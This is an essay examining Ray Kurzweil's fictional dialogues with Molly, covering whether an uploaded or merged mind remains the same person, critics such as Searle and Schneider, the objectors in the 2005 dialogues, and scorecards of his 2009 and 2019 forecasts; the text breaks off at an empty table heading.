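# Ray Kurzweil's dialogues with Molly: a fictional human who merges with machines

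## Whether the merged Molly is still Molly

Molly is a fictional woman who talks with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil in two of his books about the future of machine intelligence. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), she speaks to him from several dates up to 2099. Over that time she gradually merges with machines, first through implants and later by moving her mind out of her brain. By 2099 she has no neurons or permanent body, and she shares her mind with George, who began as her computer assistant.

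She is certain that she is still Molly, but in Chapter 3 Kurzweil uses a man called Jack to give the reader good reason to doubt it.

### Jack and his copies

Jack starts with neural implants that sharpen his hearing and sight, then gets implants for his memory. Events that had grown fuzzy become as clear as if they had just happened, including a few he would have preferred to stay fuzzy. His friends notice the improvements, but they also notice the same self-deprecating humour and silly grin. Suppose he carries on until electronic circuits have replaced his whole brain. His friends still think he is Jack, and so does he. This process is called gradual replacement, in which a mind is uploaded onto new hardware part by part while its owner goes on living.

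Kurzweil then has technicians scan Jack's whole brain at once and install the result in an electronic brain with a new body. If Jack survived the gradual process, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive this one. But if the scan does no damage, his old brain and body are still there, and he may not even know whether anyone has used the scan. The technicians could also make several new Jacks. If they check that the new one works and then destroy the old one, have they killed Jack?

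Kurzweil argues that if copying Jack and then destroying him is killing, so is a destructive scan, which installs each piece of information as it reads it. The scan may look more like a transfer, but it also copies and destroys him, only with less time between the two steps. By this reasoning, the crew in *Star Trek* die whenever they use the teleporter.

The argument rests on four claims:

1. Jack survives gradual replacement.
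2. Replacing everything at once differs only in speed, and speed can't settle whether somebody lives or dies.
3. When the scan leaves the old Jack alive, the new Jack is somebody else.
4. Destroying the old Jack, then or later, can't turn somebody else into Jack.

Each claim is easy to accept, but they can't all be true, because the first pair implies that Jack survives a destructive scan and the second implies that he doesn't.

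On the pattern view of identity, a person is a continuing pattern of information, whatever matter carries it. Kurzweil supports this by pointing out that the atoms in a brain change constantly while the person stays, much as water in a stream keeps its shape around the rocks though the water is always new. This is a decent argument that no particular atoms are necessary, but it doesn't show that having the same pattern is enough to make the new Jack the same person as the old one. If someone dug a second channel with the same rocks, the water would take the same shape, but it would be a different stream.

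The pattern argument also has a logical problem. Identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C. So if two new Jacks are both the old Jack, they are also each other, even though they can be in different places at the same time. Sharing Jack's pattern therefore isn't enough to make something Jack, since any number of things could share it. Kurzweil saw at least part of this problem. He grants the argument "some apparent merit", but then says that the old Jack, waiting for someone to extinguish him, may suddenly realise that it is flawed.

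Kurzweil later applied the argument to himself. In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) imagines someone copying him while he sleeps. The copy isn't him, since he might never learn that it existed, so copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him. But he says this is "entirely equivalent" to replacing him gradually, so gradual replacement would be the end of him too. His body also replaces its own material all the time, and he doesn't say whether this means someone else is constantly taking his place. He repeats the puzzle in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) but still declares himself a "patternist". A repost of the essay, *Who am I + What am I* (2023), doesn't resolve the dilemma.

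One of the four claims has to be given up, and philosophers disagree about which. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gave up the last one. His traveller steps into a scanner that destroys his body and sends the blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica. Later a new scanner leaves him alive on Earth with a failing heart, able to talk to the replica who will outlive him. Parfit allowed that psychological continuity amounts to identity only when it doesn't branch. Your survival then depends on whether another candidate for being you exists somewhere else, which seems too trivial a fact to settle the question. He concluded that the continuity of memory, intention and character is what matters in survival, rather than identity, and the dying man has nearly all of that continuity in his replica. The old Jack ought to find this consoling, though most people in his position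 probably wouldn't, and Parfit admitted that he had trouble holding on to the belief himself.

David Chalmers gave more weight to how a person is uploaded. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he imagines surgeons replacing one per cent of a brain every month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to name a month in which the patient dies. If the person after each month is the same as the person before it, then by transitivity the patient after month one hundred is the original patient. Chalmers thought this was the safest way to upload and said he would be happy to do it if the alternative were keeping a biological brain that was increasingly outpaced. But each step could take a minute instead of a month, so either the argument also supports survival in the fast case, or doubts about the fast case apply to the slow one too.

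Susan Schneider is the least sympathetic to Kurzweil. *Artificial You* (2019) criticizes the pattern view and treats him as a leading defender of it. She argues that a person is a concrete thing that must follow one continuous path through space, unlike a program or a tune. If the pattern view includes that condition, a person can't survive by being uploaded to a machine across the room. She also raises a problem about enhancement. If you are your pattern, then changing it enough ends you, and nobody has said how much is enough. This is a problem for Molly, though perhaps not for Jack, who keeps his grin.

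Parfit wrote fifteen years before Molly appeared, and Chalmers and Schneider argue with the theory behind her. Of the four, only Kurzweil cross-examines Molly herself.

### The cross-examination of 2099

Kurzweil asks Molly whether she ever wonders if she is the same person. She answers that of course she is, because she remembers her life before the scanning began, during the decade when portions of her mind were transferred, and since. He points out that she would have inherited Molly's memories either way. "Oh no, not this issue again," she says, and tells him that her side settled it at least twenty years ago.

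Molly can't use her memories to determine whether she is still Molly, because she would have the same ones either way. The new Jack remembers Jack's childhood exactly as well as the old Jack does, and Kurzweil concedes in his 2002 essay that his own double would remember being him.

The gradual scan is a better defence, and a decade is close to the timetable Chalmers would later propose. But it depends on what happened to the old tissue, which Kurzweil leaves out of the dialogue. If doctors shut down each region as its substitute took over, there was never a second Molly, and Chalmers's argument applies. If they left the originals running, a complete biological Molly still existed after ten years, and the speaker in 2099 is in the position of the new Jack. Kurzweil objects that the first Molly "might still have continued to exist" and gone off in some other direction. Molly calls that an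 invalid perspective but never denies that it happened.

Molly's remaining argument is the consensus in 2099 that people survive uploading. Kurzweil replies that she would think so, being on the other side, and this is a stronger reply than he makes it sound. Suppose uploading kills everybody who tries it and leaves a duplicate who believes it survived. An opinion poll in 2099 would come out the same, because the duplicates would answer in place of the dead. The people most likely to doubt the consensus are the MOSHs, "mostly original substrate humans" who still think mainly with biological neurons, and Molly says they are hard to find by then. Kurzweil admits that he can't push the issue much further, and she remarks that this is one reason it is no longer an issue. This is a quite believable forecast of how the argument might end socially, but it has no bearing on who is right.

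Kurzweil raises the question again when Molly mentions a movement for the right to die. Regulations require at least three backups of every mind, none more than ten minutes old and at least one under the authorities' control, so ending your life means terminating the running file and having all the copies destroyed. Kurzweil says the authorities could secretly keep a copy and run it later, and "you'd never know". He suggests that this contradicts the premise that people like her are the same continuous consciousness as the originals. Molly says it doesn't follow, but when he asks her to explain, she tells him he wouldn't understand. He reminds her that she had said MOSHs could understand almost anything, and she ends up confused.

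Molly was right the first time. "You'd never know" holds only if the person who wakes up isn't you, so Kurzweil is assuming his conclusion. On the pattern view, you would know immediately, because you would wake with up to ten minutes of memory missing and discover that the authorities had lied. The movement's demand also makes most sense if Molly is right about identity. If a copy would be somebody else, terminating the running file would be enough to end you, and the backups would raise the separate question of whether you want a successor.

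Molly has a problem if the authorities run one of her three backups while she is still talking, because two people would then remember the conversation up to ten minutes ago. If they ran all three, there would be four. A society that keeps three backups of everyone could put anyone in Jack's predicament at any time, and Molly doesn't explain what would follow.

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, thought Kurzweil hadn't faced this at all. If there are a million copies of me, he asked, who votes, who owns my house, and who is my spouse married to? His criticism is slightly unfair, because Chapter 3 mentions more than one new Jack, and in 2029 Molly works with a census commission that has trouble counting virtual persons who split and combine. By 2099, the commission has switched to counting computation instead of people, but that doesn't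 answer Searle's question about who owns the house.

### Molly plus George

Kurzweil treats merging, the reverse of copying, mostly as comedy. Molly describes her merger with George as two societies joining, drawing on Marvin Minsky's picture of a mind as a society of simpler minds. Kurzweil asks if this is like the female spider devouring the little male. She replies that George is the big spider, and that his mind is perhaps like a big solar system. They can still separate their "outer layers", which she tells Kurzweil to think of as personalities, but they always share their knowledge. She has kept her old personality for its sentimental value, though her favourites are a few that George came up with.

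If Kurzweil is talking to one person after the merger, that person can't be both Molly and George. Otherwise Molly would be George, and in 2029 they were clearly two: George was helping Molly's son with his homework while she chatted with Kurzweil. A pattern theorist might identify the merged mind with whichever of them contributed more, which would be George. Molly would then be a personality that George adopts to talk to a visitor from 1999.

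The case for counting them as two people rests on those separable outer layers and on Molly's insistence that she and George can still make love. But personalities are a poor way to count people in this world. In 2029, Molly explains that George could submit thousands of them to the census if he wanted to. Under the outer layers there is a common store of knowledge and what she calls "one big happy society".

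Parfit would say that once we know which memories and traits came from where and how they now work together, we know everything, and asking whether the result is "really" Molly adds nothing. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace more and more of his cells with ones modelled on Greta Garbo's, until the patient is just like Garbo. Somewhere in the middle, he argued, the question of whether he is still there has no answer. He compared fusion to marriage, which can turn out very well or very badly, and thought a person could reasonably see a good fusion as nothing like death.

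This view fits the 2099 dialogue best, but Molly can't adopt it and keep everything else she says. When she explains why the census stopped counting persons, she quotes Iris Murdoch on how hard it is to tell where one person ends and another begins. Yet a few lines earlier she had no doubt about who she was. If persons have no clear boundaries in 2099, she should have told Kurzweil that his question was empty, or that much of the old Molly survives in her. She does still have the memories, the giggle and the closeness to her children, but she also has a symphony in frequencies no unenhanced human can hear. Schneider's question about enhancement is whether enough remains for her to be the same person, and the pattern view sets no threshold.

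*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) returns to merging with less disagreement. In the dialogue from chapter 7, Ray wonders why he has the experiences of this particular person and not, say, those of the singer Alanis Morissette. Molly 2004, the present-day Molly, says it's because that's who he is. Charles Darwin, one of the historical guests, calls the question a tautology and adds that people create who they are. Ray agrees, saying that thoughts shape the brain that produces them. Molly 2104, her future counterpart, says she can change who she is quite readily because she is nonbiological. When she's in the mood, she says, she can combine her thought patterns with somebody else's into a merged identity, and Molly 2004 replies that in her day they call this falling in love.

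Charles and Molly 2104 have answered a different question from Ray's. "Who I am" can mean my character, which I can remake, or it can mean which individual I am. A man who reforms completely still owes the debts he had before. Ray complains in the same conversation that talk about consciousness always turns to psychology or behaviour, and this one does too. The merger that Molly 2104 describes also sounds optional and perhaps temporary, while the Molly of 2099 and George are never apart. If two people come out of a merger with their separate pasts intact, it is easier to say that both survived it, but that doesn't settle who was there during the merger.

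Later in the chapter, Molly 2004 takes the plainest position in either book, that she is basically this brain and body. After a short discussion of gut bacteria and intrusive dreams, she accepts that the boundary is unclear and starts to find merging appealing. She concedes too quickly, because she can be unsure whether her lunch is part of her yet without being unsure whether George is.

### Whether anyone is there

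All of this assumes that the merged Molly is conscious. If she isn't, it matters much less whether she is still Molly.

Searle's review, "I Married a Computer", never mentions Molly, but its argument applies to her. He accuses Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a process with its duplication. He argues that a computer model of a brain need not be conscious, even if it produces convincing claims of consciousness, just as a perfect computer model of the stomach won't digest a pizza. This draws on his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to produce perfect Chinese answers without understanding any of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

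Searle has no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of something other than neurons, provided it duplicates their power to cause consciousness. Jack's implants might meet that condition. Searle's complaint is that Kurzweil, by appealing to such replacement parts, abandons his own thesis that we will become "software, not hardware". By Searle's standard, Molly might have survived the loss of her neurons. The greater danger to her comes later, when she gives up having any medium of her own and becomes a file that can run anywhere on the Web.

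Kurzweil's reply to Searle was in circulation by July 2001, when Angelica (2001) posted excerpts in *RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software*, ahead of a book of debates with Kurzweil's critics. Kurzweil used the reply again in 2005. He argues that the man in the room is only a processor and that any understanding belongs to the whole system, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons does. He also takes Searle's sentence about computers shuffling meaningless symbols and replaces computers with brains and symbols with neurotransmitters, so that it implies people understand nothing either. The reply shows that the system's lack of understanding doesn't follow from the man's. It doesn't answer Searle's point about causal powers, but Kurzweil says that he too means to duplicate the relevant powers of the brain. The two then differ mainly over whether the right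 computation produces those powers, and neither has a way to test that.

Colin McGinn, another philosopher, sided with Searle on the Chinese Room. In *Hello, HAL*, his review for The New York Times, McGinn (1999) ranked Kurzweil's book the best of three on machine intelligence. But he called the Chinese Room "devastating", according to *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* by Moravec (1999), who wrote one of the other two books. Moravec replied that a human following the rules would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. That is a reason to distrust intuitions about the room, though it doesn't show that the room understands. Their dispute is about machines in general, but it fits Molly closely, since readers know her only through conversation.

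The best argument on Molly's side is again Chalmers's. If replacing neurons one at a time with exact functional equivalents destroyed consciousness, it would either vanish at a single neuron or fade away while the patient sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness depends on how the brain is organised, whatever it is made of. Molly's replacements were upgrades rather than exact equivalents, so the argument applies to her only if it can be extended to cover them.

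Kurzweil claims less here than his critics suggest. In 1999 he tells Molly that there is no way to tell whether an entity is conscious. His 2002 essay describes the coming acceptance of conscious machines as "a political and psychological prediction", which science won't be able to verify. The reader is left with Molly's word, which may be unreliable. She has a recurring dream of walking through empty buildings, which ends in dread. Then the dread goes away and she can't think about the dream. Kurzweil guesses that an antidepression algorithm is responsible, and she wonders whether to override it. If he is right, her software removes at least some disturbing thoughts before she can examine them, so her lack of doubt is weaker evidence that she is still Molly. In the epilogue he asks her whether she feels pain, and she doesn't answer.

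## How the 2005 dialogues answer people who object

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil voices most of the doubts himself, and Molly reassures him from further and further into the future. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gives most of the doubts to other characters. He appears as Ray, who looks forward to the singularity, his name for a time around 2045 when machine intelligence has grown enough to transform human life and people merge with it. Molly 2004 isn't sure she wants any of this, while Molly 2104 has been through it and recommends it. George 2048 is a polite machine intelligence. The guests include Ned Ludd, the legendary leader of the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s; an environmentalist called Bill; Sigmund Freud; Charles Darwin; the psychedelic drug advocate Timothy Leary; and Bill Gates of Microsoft.

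These are the conversations that matter most for the objections:

| Where | Who speaks | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1 | Ray, both Mollys, George 2048, Ludd, Darwin, Leary | Whether Molly can stay as she is |
| End of chapter 5 | Ray, Ludd | Whether a superintelligent machine is human |
| Chapter 6, on the body | Ray, Bill the environmentalist | Replacing the body |
| Chapter 6, on the brain | Ray, both Mollys, George 2048, Freud, Leary, Ludd | Virtual reality |
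| Chapter 6, on longevity | Both Mollys | Whether a person is "just a file" |
| Chapter 6, on the cosmos | Both Mollys, George 2048, Darwin, Leary, Ludd | What intelligence will do with the universe |
| Chapter 7 | Ray with Gates, then with both Mollys, Freud and Darwin | Religion, consciousness, identity |
| End of chapter 8 | Ray, Molly 2004, Darwin, Ludd | Defence against rogue machines |

### Ludd and the marble

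In the 1999 dialogues, Molly remarks that Ludd probably never existed. In the 2005 dialogues, Ludd tells her that he hid from the English authorities for a few years, which might explain her doubt.

Kurzweil's main scene is a short conversation between two bacteria two billion years ago. One predicts that cells will band together into enormous organisms that make music. Its friend worries about losing their "basic bacteriumity", and the first promises that there will be no loss and that little bacteria will still be floating around. The scene makes the friend's worry look foolish, because we are the enormous organisms and we're glad it happened. But this doesn't answer the friend, who was asking what bacteria would gain, since bacteria have never enjoyed the music.

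Ludd then complains that the coming intelligences will be worse than the textile machines he fought in 1812. Back then one man with a machine did the work of twelve, and now Ray is talking about a machine the size of a marble that outperforms all of humanity. Ray replies that it will only outperform the biological part of humanity, because the marble is human too. Ludd asks how something can be human if it doesn't eat, breathe or have sex. Ray says that people are going to merge with their technology, and that being human has always meant extending our reach. Ludd says that by that reasoning we're basically bacteria, since we evolved from them too. Ray agrees that we evolved from bacteria and calls the singularity our destiny.

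None of this helps the other eleven men. Ludd objects that people are losing their work, but Ray turns this into a question about what to call the machine. The textile workers of 1812 would have been just as poor if someone had told them the new machines were human. Ray's standard is also so broad that the machines Ludd fought should count as human, because they extended their owners' reach.

Kurzweil discusses jobs in the prose of chapter 6, outside the dialogue with Ludd. He writes that a century earlier, farms employed 30 per cent of American workers and factories another 30 per cent, and that both figures have since dropped below 3 per cent. (The factory figure is too low, as manufacturing still employed about a tenth of American workers in 2004.) Meanwhile, new occupations appeared, such as web designer. He expects machines to take over virtually all routine physical and mental work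 within a couple of decades. He also expects physical products to cost pennies per pound to make, and people to work at creating knowledge and providing personal services.

This is a reasonable answer to the Ludd of 1812, whose grandchildren mostly found other work. It works less well against machines that can think. People who left the farm could move into jobs that needed a mind, because no machine had one. Kurzweil relies on merging to expand the human intellect for the creative work that remains, which leaves open how someone who would rather not merge will earn a living.

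### Bill and the body

Bill enters the dialogue after Kurzweil has explained how nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, will replace one organ after another. Kurzweil expects the heart, lungs, stomach, liver, kidneys and bowels to be gone by the early 2030s. The skeleton, skin, sex organs, sense organs, mouth and brain would remain, though he proposes changing the skeleton too. Bill objects that there would be no human being left. A car travels faster than a person, he says, and we don't consider cars human.

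Ray has a good reply to the car example. Every machine Bill has encountered is less subtle and less creative than a person, so his idea of a machine may not fit the ones that are coming. Ray also asks, twice, where Bill would draw the line, given that people already have artificial parts. Kurzweil repeats the question in chapter 7, where he wonders whether we should call people human if they have up to 650 million nanobots and posthuman if they have more. The question is fair to anyone who thinks there is an exact boundary, but a distinction can be real without one, just as some men have beards and others don't even though nobody can say how many hairs make a beard.

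Bill accepts replacing diseased or disabled organs but rejects replacing healthy ones to exceed human ability. Ray answers that they disagree about what being human is. Bill thinks our limitations are part of it, while Ray thinks the essence is our ability to reach beyond them, and points out that we didn't stay on the ground or even on the planet. Ray could instead have challenged Bill's distinction, since a vaccine improves on a healthy immune system and it isn't obvious whether an eighty-year-old heart is diseased or just old.

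Spaceflight shows that people like to get past their limits, and Bill could happily agree. But it doesn't show that people would still be human after replacing the parts of themselves that had the limits, because the astronauts kept the bodies they had.

Kurzweil could also have given Bill better lines. Bill says we would lose something "indefinable", and later "ineffable", which makes him easy to dismiss. Bill shares a first name and an occupation with Bill McKibben, whose book *Enough* argues that we already have sufficient technology, though Kurzweil doesn't say he had McKibben in mind. In chapter 8, Kurzweil replies to McKibben that more technology could cure cancer and end poverty. That is a strong reply to anyone who wants to stop progress altogether, but it doesn't answer the Bill of chapter 6, who has no objection to relieving suffering.

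Kurzweil is much ruder to objectors in his own prose than Ray is in the dialogues. He calls opposition to changing human nature "fundamentalist humanism" and says it will fail because people will find the new therapies irresistible. He may well be right about what people will buy, but Bill could believe the whole forecast and still be sorry about it.

### Whether Molly can stay as she is

Molly 2004 raises the book's most important objection in chapter 1. She is already struggling to keep up with the pace of change. When George offers to be her assistant, she suspects that he will keep her happy but uninformed. He says she'll be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but that would require enhancement. She asks what happens if she wants to stay as she is, and he promises to be devoted to her anyway.

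Ludd predicts that humans will become contented pets, and credits the idea to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against technology. Molly worries that if she stays biological, she'll use matter and energy that could run a billion virtual Mollys and Georges, all thinking faster than she does. She expects "a lot of pressure to go over to the other side."

Ray answers that preserving Molly would take few resources, since she represents a tiny fraction of the available matter and the entire biosphere is less than a millionth of what the solar system contains. He says the intelligence of the future will want to preserve its biological heritage, just as we seek to preserve the rain forest. Molly replies that this is just what she was afraid of.

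The rain forest is a particularly bad example for Ray to use, because it keeps shrinking as people take the land, even though many others revere it. He shows that a well-disposed superintelligence could spare the resources to keep Molly, but not that it will stay well disposed or that all of them will be. Darwin then mentions that the biosphere includes a lot of the carbon, but unfortunately nobody pursues the point. In chapter 8, Kurzweil explains that the main designs for nanobots use carbon as a building block, and that living things would be an ideal source of it for rogue nanobots.

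Ludd returns to the subject in chapter 6 and makes a rather better case. When Molly 2004 tries to imagine how the art of the singularity will compare with the art of 2004, Ludd suggests comparing our art with that of bacteria. Molly 2004 says she has seen some artistic mould patterns, and admits that she wiped them away. George has already assured her that he doesn't think of people as bacteria. But Molly 2104 points out that he belongs only to the age of merging, so he can't speak for the later age when intelligence fills the universe. Nobody answers Ludd, and Leary says that the universe will be flying like a bird.

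Opponents of merging never speak in the 1999 dialogues. Readers only hear of a Remember York movement and a Florence Manifesto, and of a law that protects the MOSHs by 2099. York is where the authorities hanged a group of Luddites in 1813, and Florence, Colorado, is where Kaczynski was in prison when the book came out. People in the earlier book may legally decline to merge, but Kurzweil writes that by 2099 humans without neural implants can't meaningfully take part in dialogue with those who have them. The MOSHs' rights therefore depend on the people with implants, because the MOSHs can't follow a debate about whether to repeal those rights.

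Molly 2004 nearly raises this problem in chapter 8. The fighting between good and bad nanobots makes her feel like a "hapless bystander", and she says that at least in 2004 she has a voice and a vote. Ray sees no reason for that to change. He is talking about the 2020s and 2030s, so he isn't strictly contradicting the earlier book, but by 2099 there would be good reason for it to change.

Ray has a point here. A person who refuses to learn to read also misses most of the public discussion, and that doesn't mean everybody else should have stayed illiterate. Molly likewise has no right to keep other people slow. But nobody doubts that a person survives learning to read, while it's far from clear that the merged Molly is still Molly. If she isn't, merging doesn't keep her in the conversation, because somebody else takes part in her place.

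Kurzweil's best defence is that merging starts out reversible. In chapter 6 he notes that nanobots enter the brain through the bloodstream without surgery and can all leave on command, so a person could try merging for a month. This is less reassuring over time, because he also expects the machine part of a person's thinking to be billions of times more capable than the biological part by the 2040s. Taking out the machine part at that stage would remove nearly all of Molly's mind. In chapter 8 he says governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains. None of the characters tells Molly this, though she would probably want to know before agreeing to merge.

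In *The Large and Small Powers of Ten*, a review of the book, Jolly worries about the same imbalance. He writes that the people who understand these technologies will control them, while those who mostly consume them won't understand them. Molly raises a similar concern about virtual reality. When Ray says that leaving a bad experience will be like hanging up the phone, she replies that this assumes you still control the software. He agrees that we need to be concerned about that.

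Ray's replies often end by conceding that a risk remains. When Darwin asks what happens if a hacker tells the protective nanobots to copy themselves endlessly, Ray says we'll have to be careful. At the end of chapter 8, Ray says that strong AI, meaning AI at or above the human level, will protect us from malevolent nanotechnology. Ludd adds, "Assuming it's on our side," and Ray replies, "Indeed."

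Kurzweil writes that no purely technical strategy will work against a hostile superintelligence, and he recommends fostering good values in society so that the machines will reflect them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he admits. He also expects strong AI to share our values because it will be embedded in our bodies and brains, and so "it will be us." He gives the same answer about jobs and about understanding George, but it doesn't help people who don't merge with machines.

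### Who writes the objections

The dialogues are easy to follow, which is why Kurzweil included them. Jolly found the book's definitions of the singularity vague and thought the "playful exchanges" gave a more complete picture of it. He also admitted that Kurzweil's mechanical account of the mind frightened him and that he had trouble forming a clear argument against it. In chapter 7, Freud asks Ray whether he'd like to be Alanis Morissette, but a reader in Jolly's position could use a character who argues forcefully against Ray.

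Kurzweil writes both sides of the dialogues, which is the obvious complaint against them, but he doesn't abuse this as much as he might have. Ludd and Bill are never persuaded, and Ludd gets several of the best lines. In his acknowledgments, Kurzweil also thanks Gates, the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for permission to include their dialogues and for ideas that went into them, so at least three speakers had some say in their parts. But Gates opens by saying that he agrees with Ray 99 per cent, and the opponents who would have agreed least are dead, imaginary or, in Bill's case, identified only by a first name.

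The dialogues' use of characters from the future to answer objections is a bigger problem. When Molly 2004 worries about the plants and animals, George tells her that keeping them has been the consensus for several years. His assurance isn't evidence, because he exists only if Kurzweil's forecast comes true, and he is polite only if it turns out well. If the machines had turned on humans, nobody like Molly 2104 would be around to report it.

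Kurzweil also divides Molly by date rather than by what she chose. Molly 2104 remembers losing the only copy of her senior thesis, so she is supposed to be the same woman a century later. When Molly 2004 asks whether she may remain as she is, readers therefore already know from the cast list that she won't. A third Molly, who had refused to merge and was still biological in 2104, could have told her whether the reverence lasted and whether anyone still explained things to her.

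At the end of the 2099 dialogue, Molly kisses Kurzweil goodbye and tells him that she is ready to do or be anything he wants. A character with that attitude is unlikely to challenge him much. Molly 2004 is a clear improvement because she is funny and stays unimpressed when George reports that virtual reality has been a boon for sex workers. Still, the only women in the conversations listed above are two versions of Molly, and she spends much of her time listening to men explain the future. Kurzweil might say that he identifies with her. At a conference in 2001 he performed as Ramona, a computer-generated young woman who copied his movements and sang "White Rabbit" in his altered voice, and he describes becoming her as profound and moving. That makes Molly more sympathetic, but she is still no more independent of him.

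In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil talks with Cassandra instead of Molly. The name is an odd choice for a character who questions someone else's predictions, because the Cassandra of Greek myth was a prophet who was always right and never believed. The new dialogue is fairer in one way, since only Ray and Cassandra speak and no character from the future vouches for him.

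## How the forecasts in Molly's world turned out

Anyone can now check some of Kurzweil's forecasts. In the 1999 book, Molly speaks from 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. As of December 2026, the first two dates have passed and 2029 is about two years away. Each of her conversations follows a chapter of ordinary predictions about the same year, and the people who checked the book's forecasts mostly checked those chapters.

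### Marking the chapter on 2009

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009, giving each a verdict and a short defence. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Together, the first two groups give him a success rate of 86 per cent.

*Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, has a table with different numbers, which also come from Kurzweil. Of 108 predictions, it lists 89 as entirely correct, 13 as essentially correct, 3 as partially correct, 2 as about ten years off and 1 as "just wrong". The first two groups make up 94 per cent. Kurzweil sent these figures in January 2010 to Michael Anissimov, a blogger who had named seven predictions that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil hadn't yet released the full essay when Rennie wrote.

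The book hadn't changed, so Kurzweil most likely got the extra 39 predictions by dividing the text more finely. In the essay, for example, he counts two predictions in a sentence saying that phone calls are mostly wireless and routinely include moving images. The longer list didn't make his record look better, because the number of partially correct predictions grew from 3 to 17.

Rennie's main objection is that many of the predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If he only meant that small devices would do much of the work of computers, this was already happening, since some of his audience probably had smartphones. Similarly, the 1999 book says people in 2009 typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil calls this essentially correct, and reaches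 nearly a dozen by counting the printer on the desk. He adds that chips with several cores will soon raise the number, because he counts each core as a computer.

Whether the forecasts came true depends a lot on what "common" means. The book says three-dimensional chips are commonly used in 2009, and Kurzweil faults critics for denying that this happened, although he also cites a forecast that one major type would have only 6 per cent of the market by 2015. When critics said that displays which project images onto the eye had not arrived, he replied that he had predicted only that they would exist. He is stricter about his forecast of speech-to-text devices for deaf people, which he rates as only partially correct because the technology existed but few deaf people used it.

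The forecast about translating telephones shows how hard these predictions can be to grade. Kurzweil predicted in the chapter that the phones would be commonly used in 2009 for many pairs of languages. Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between English and Spanish, came out in October of that year. Kurzweil cites it in rating this prediction "essentially correct" under communication and a prediction about the same technology "correct" under disabilities. Most people in 2009 had never used anything like it. By 2026 speech translation is an ordinary feature of smartphones, and some of them translate live calls, so he was right about the technology but expected it to be in common use roughly a decade too early.

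Kurzweil is even more generous about his forecast of walking machines. The chapter says they let paraplegic people walk and climb stairs. His main example is the iBot, a wheelchair that climbs stairs but doesn't enable its user to walk.

Kurzweil also takes credit for predictions he calls essentially correct, which he expected to come true within a couple of years. He argues that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by two years. This is a fair reply to someone who said "never". But he says in the same essay that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and Rennie points out that a business that relied on Kurzweil's date for speech translation could be in trouble. Timing also matters to Molly, who is about fifty in 2029 and would be about eighty if her implants came thirty years late.

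Kurzweil also complains that critics pick out his failures and ignore everything else. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong avoided this by listing 172 predictions for 2009 and recruiting nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. One of the nine rated all 172. Of the volunteers' ratings, 42 per cent were true or weakly true, 46 per cent were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. A separate group of volunteers from the website Youtopia was harsher, with 30 per cent of ratings on the true side and 57 per cent on the false side. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

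Even this method depends on how the list divides the text into predictions. In the chapter, intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, but local roads are still mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counts this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, and later complained that the second was trivial. That gives Kurzweil one out of two, although the technology he forecast didn't arrive and his correct prediction was only that it wouldn't be everywhere. Splitting can also lower his score, because he loses a mark for every statement that depends on the same mistake.

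The volunteers may also not have kept up with the latest products, while Kurzweil, who makes and sells some of them, may overestimate how widespread they are. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested showing the assessors Kurzweil's defences to see how many marks they would change. I expect they would change some marks on the obscure gadgets and very few on the wheelchair.

### Marking the chapter on 2019

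Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four people took part, and 24 marked every statement. He gave each person the list in a random order and told them to ignore the pandemic, which had just moved most meetings and lessons online and would have made a couple of failed predictions look true.

Kurzweil did much worse. More than half of the judgements were an outright "false", and only about a quarter were true or weakly true. The assessors were unanimous on just five statements, all of which they called false. Forecasts about virtual reality accounted for much of the poor result.

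Some of those statements have since become more accurate. The chapter says people talk to computers in ordinary language and are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities, which describes 2026 better than 2019. Armstrong suggested marking the list again in 2029 and 2039, to see whether Kurzweil was ten years early or expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. This is worth doing, but the score will almost certainly rise no matter who made the predictions, because most of them stay true once they come true.

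### Marking Molly

These counts exclude the conversations with Molly. Kurzweil's essay follows the headings of the 2009 chapter, from computers to philosophy, and has no heading for her conversation. Armstrong's statements also come from the chapters.

Rennie mentions Molly once, when discussing cancer. In the chapter, Kurzweil suggests only that new drugs will help to reduce it. Molly then tells him that he understated the progress, and that treatments such as drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He answers that he wasn't willing to predict that. Rennie rightly calls this having it both ways, because Kurzweil could have cited Molly's claim if the drugs had worked that well. They didn't, so he can cite the chapter's more cautious forecast instead.

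Molly also reports some of Kurzweil's predictions as failures. In 2019 she tells him that women didn't prefer female personalities for their computer assistants, though he had said they would, and calls this "another miss". He protests that the prediction was for 2009, and she remembers that she did have a female assistant then. The chapter predicts one outcome and Molly reports the other, so Kurzweil can claim to have been right whatever women choose. The joke is likeable, but a miss he invented himself doesn't count against him. It also makes Molly seem like an honest witness, which helps him when she moves on to the implants.

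A fairer test is to treat whatever she describes in her own world as a forecast:

| Year | What Molly says | What was true then | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
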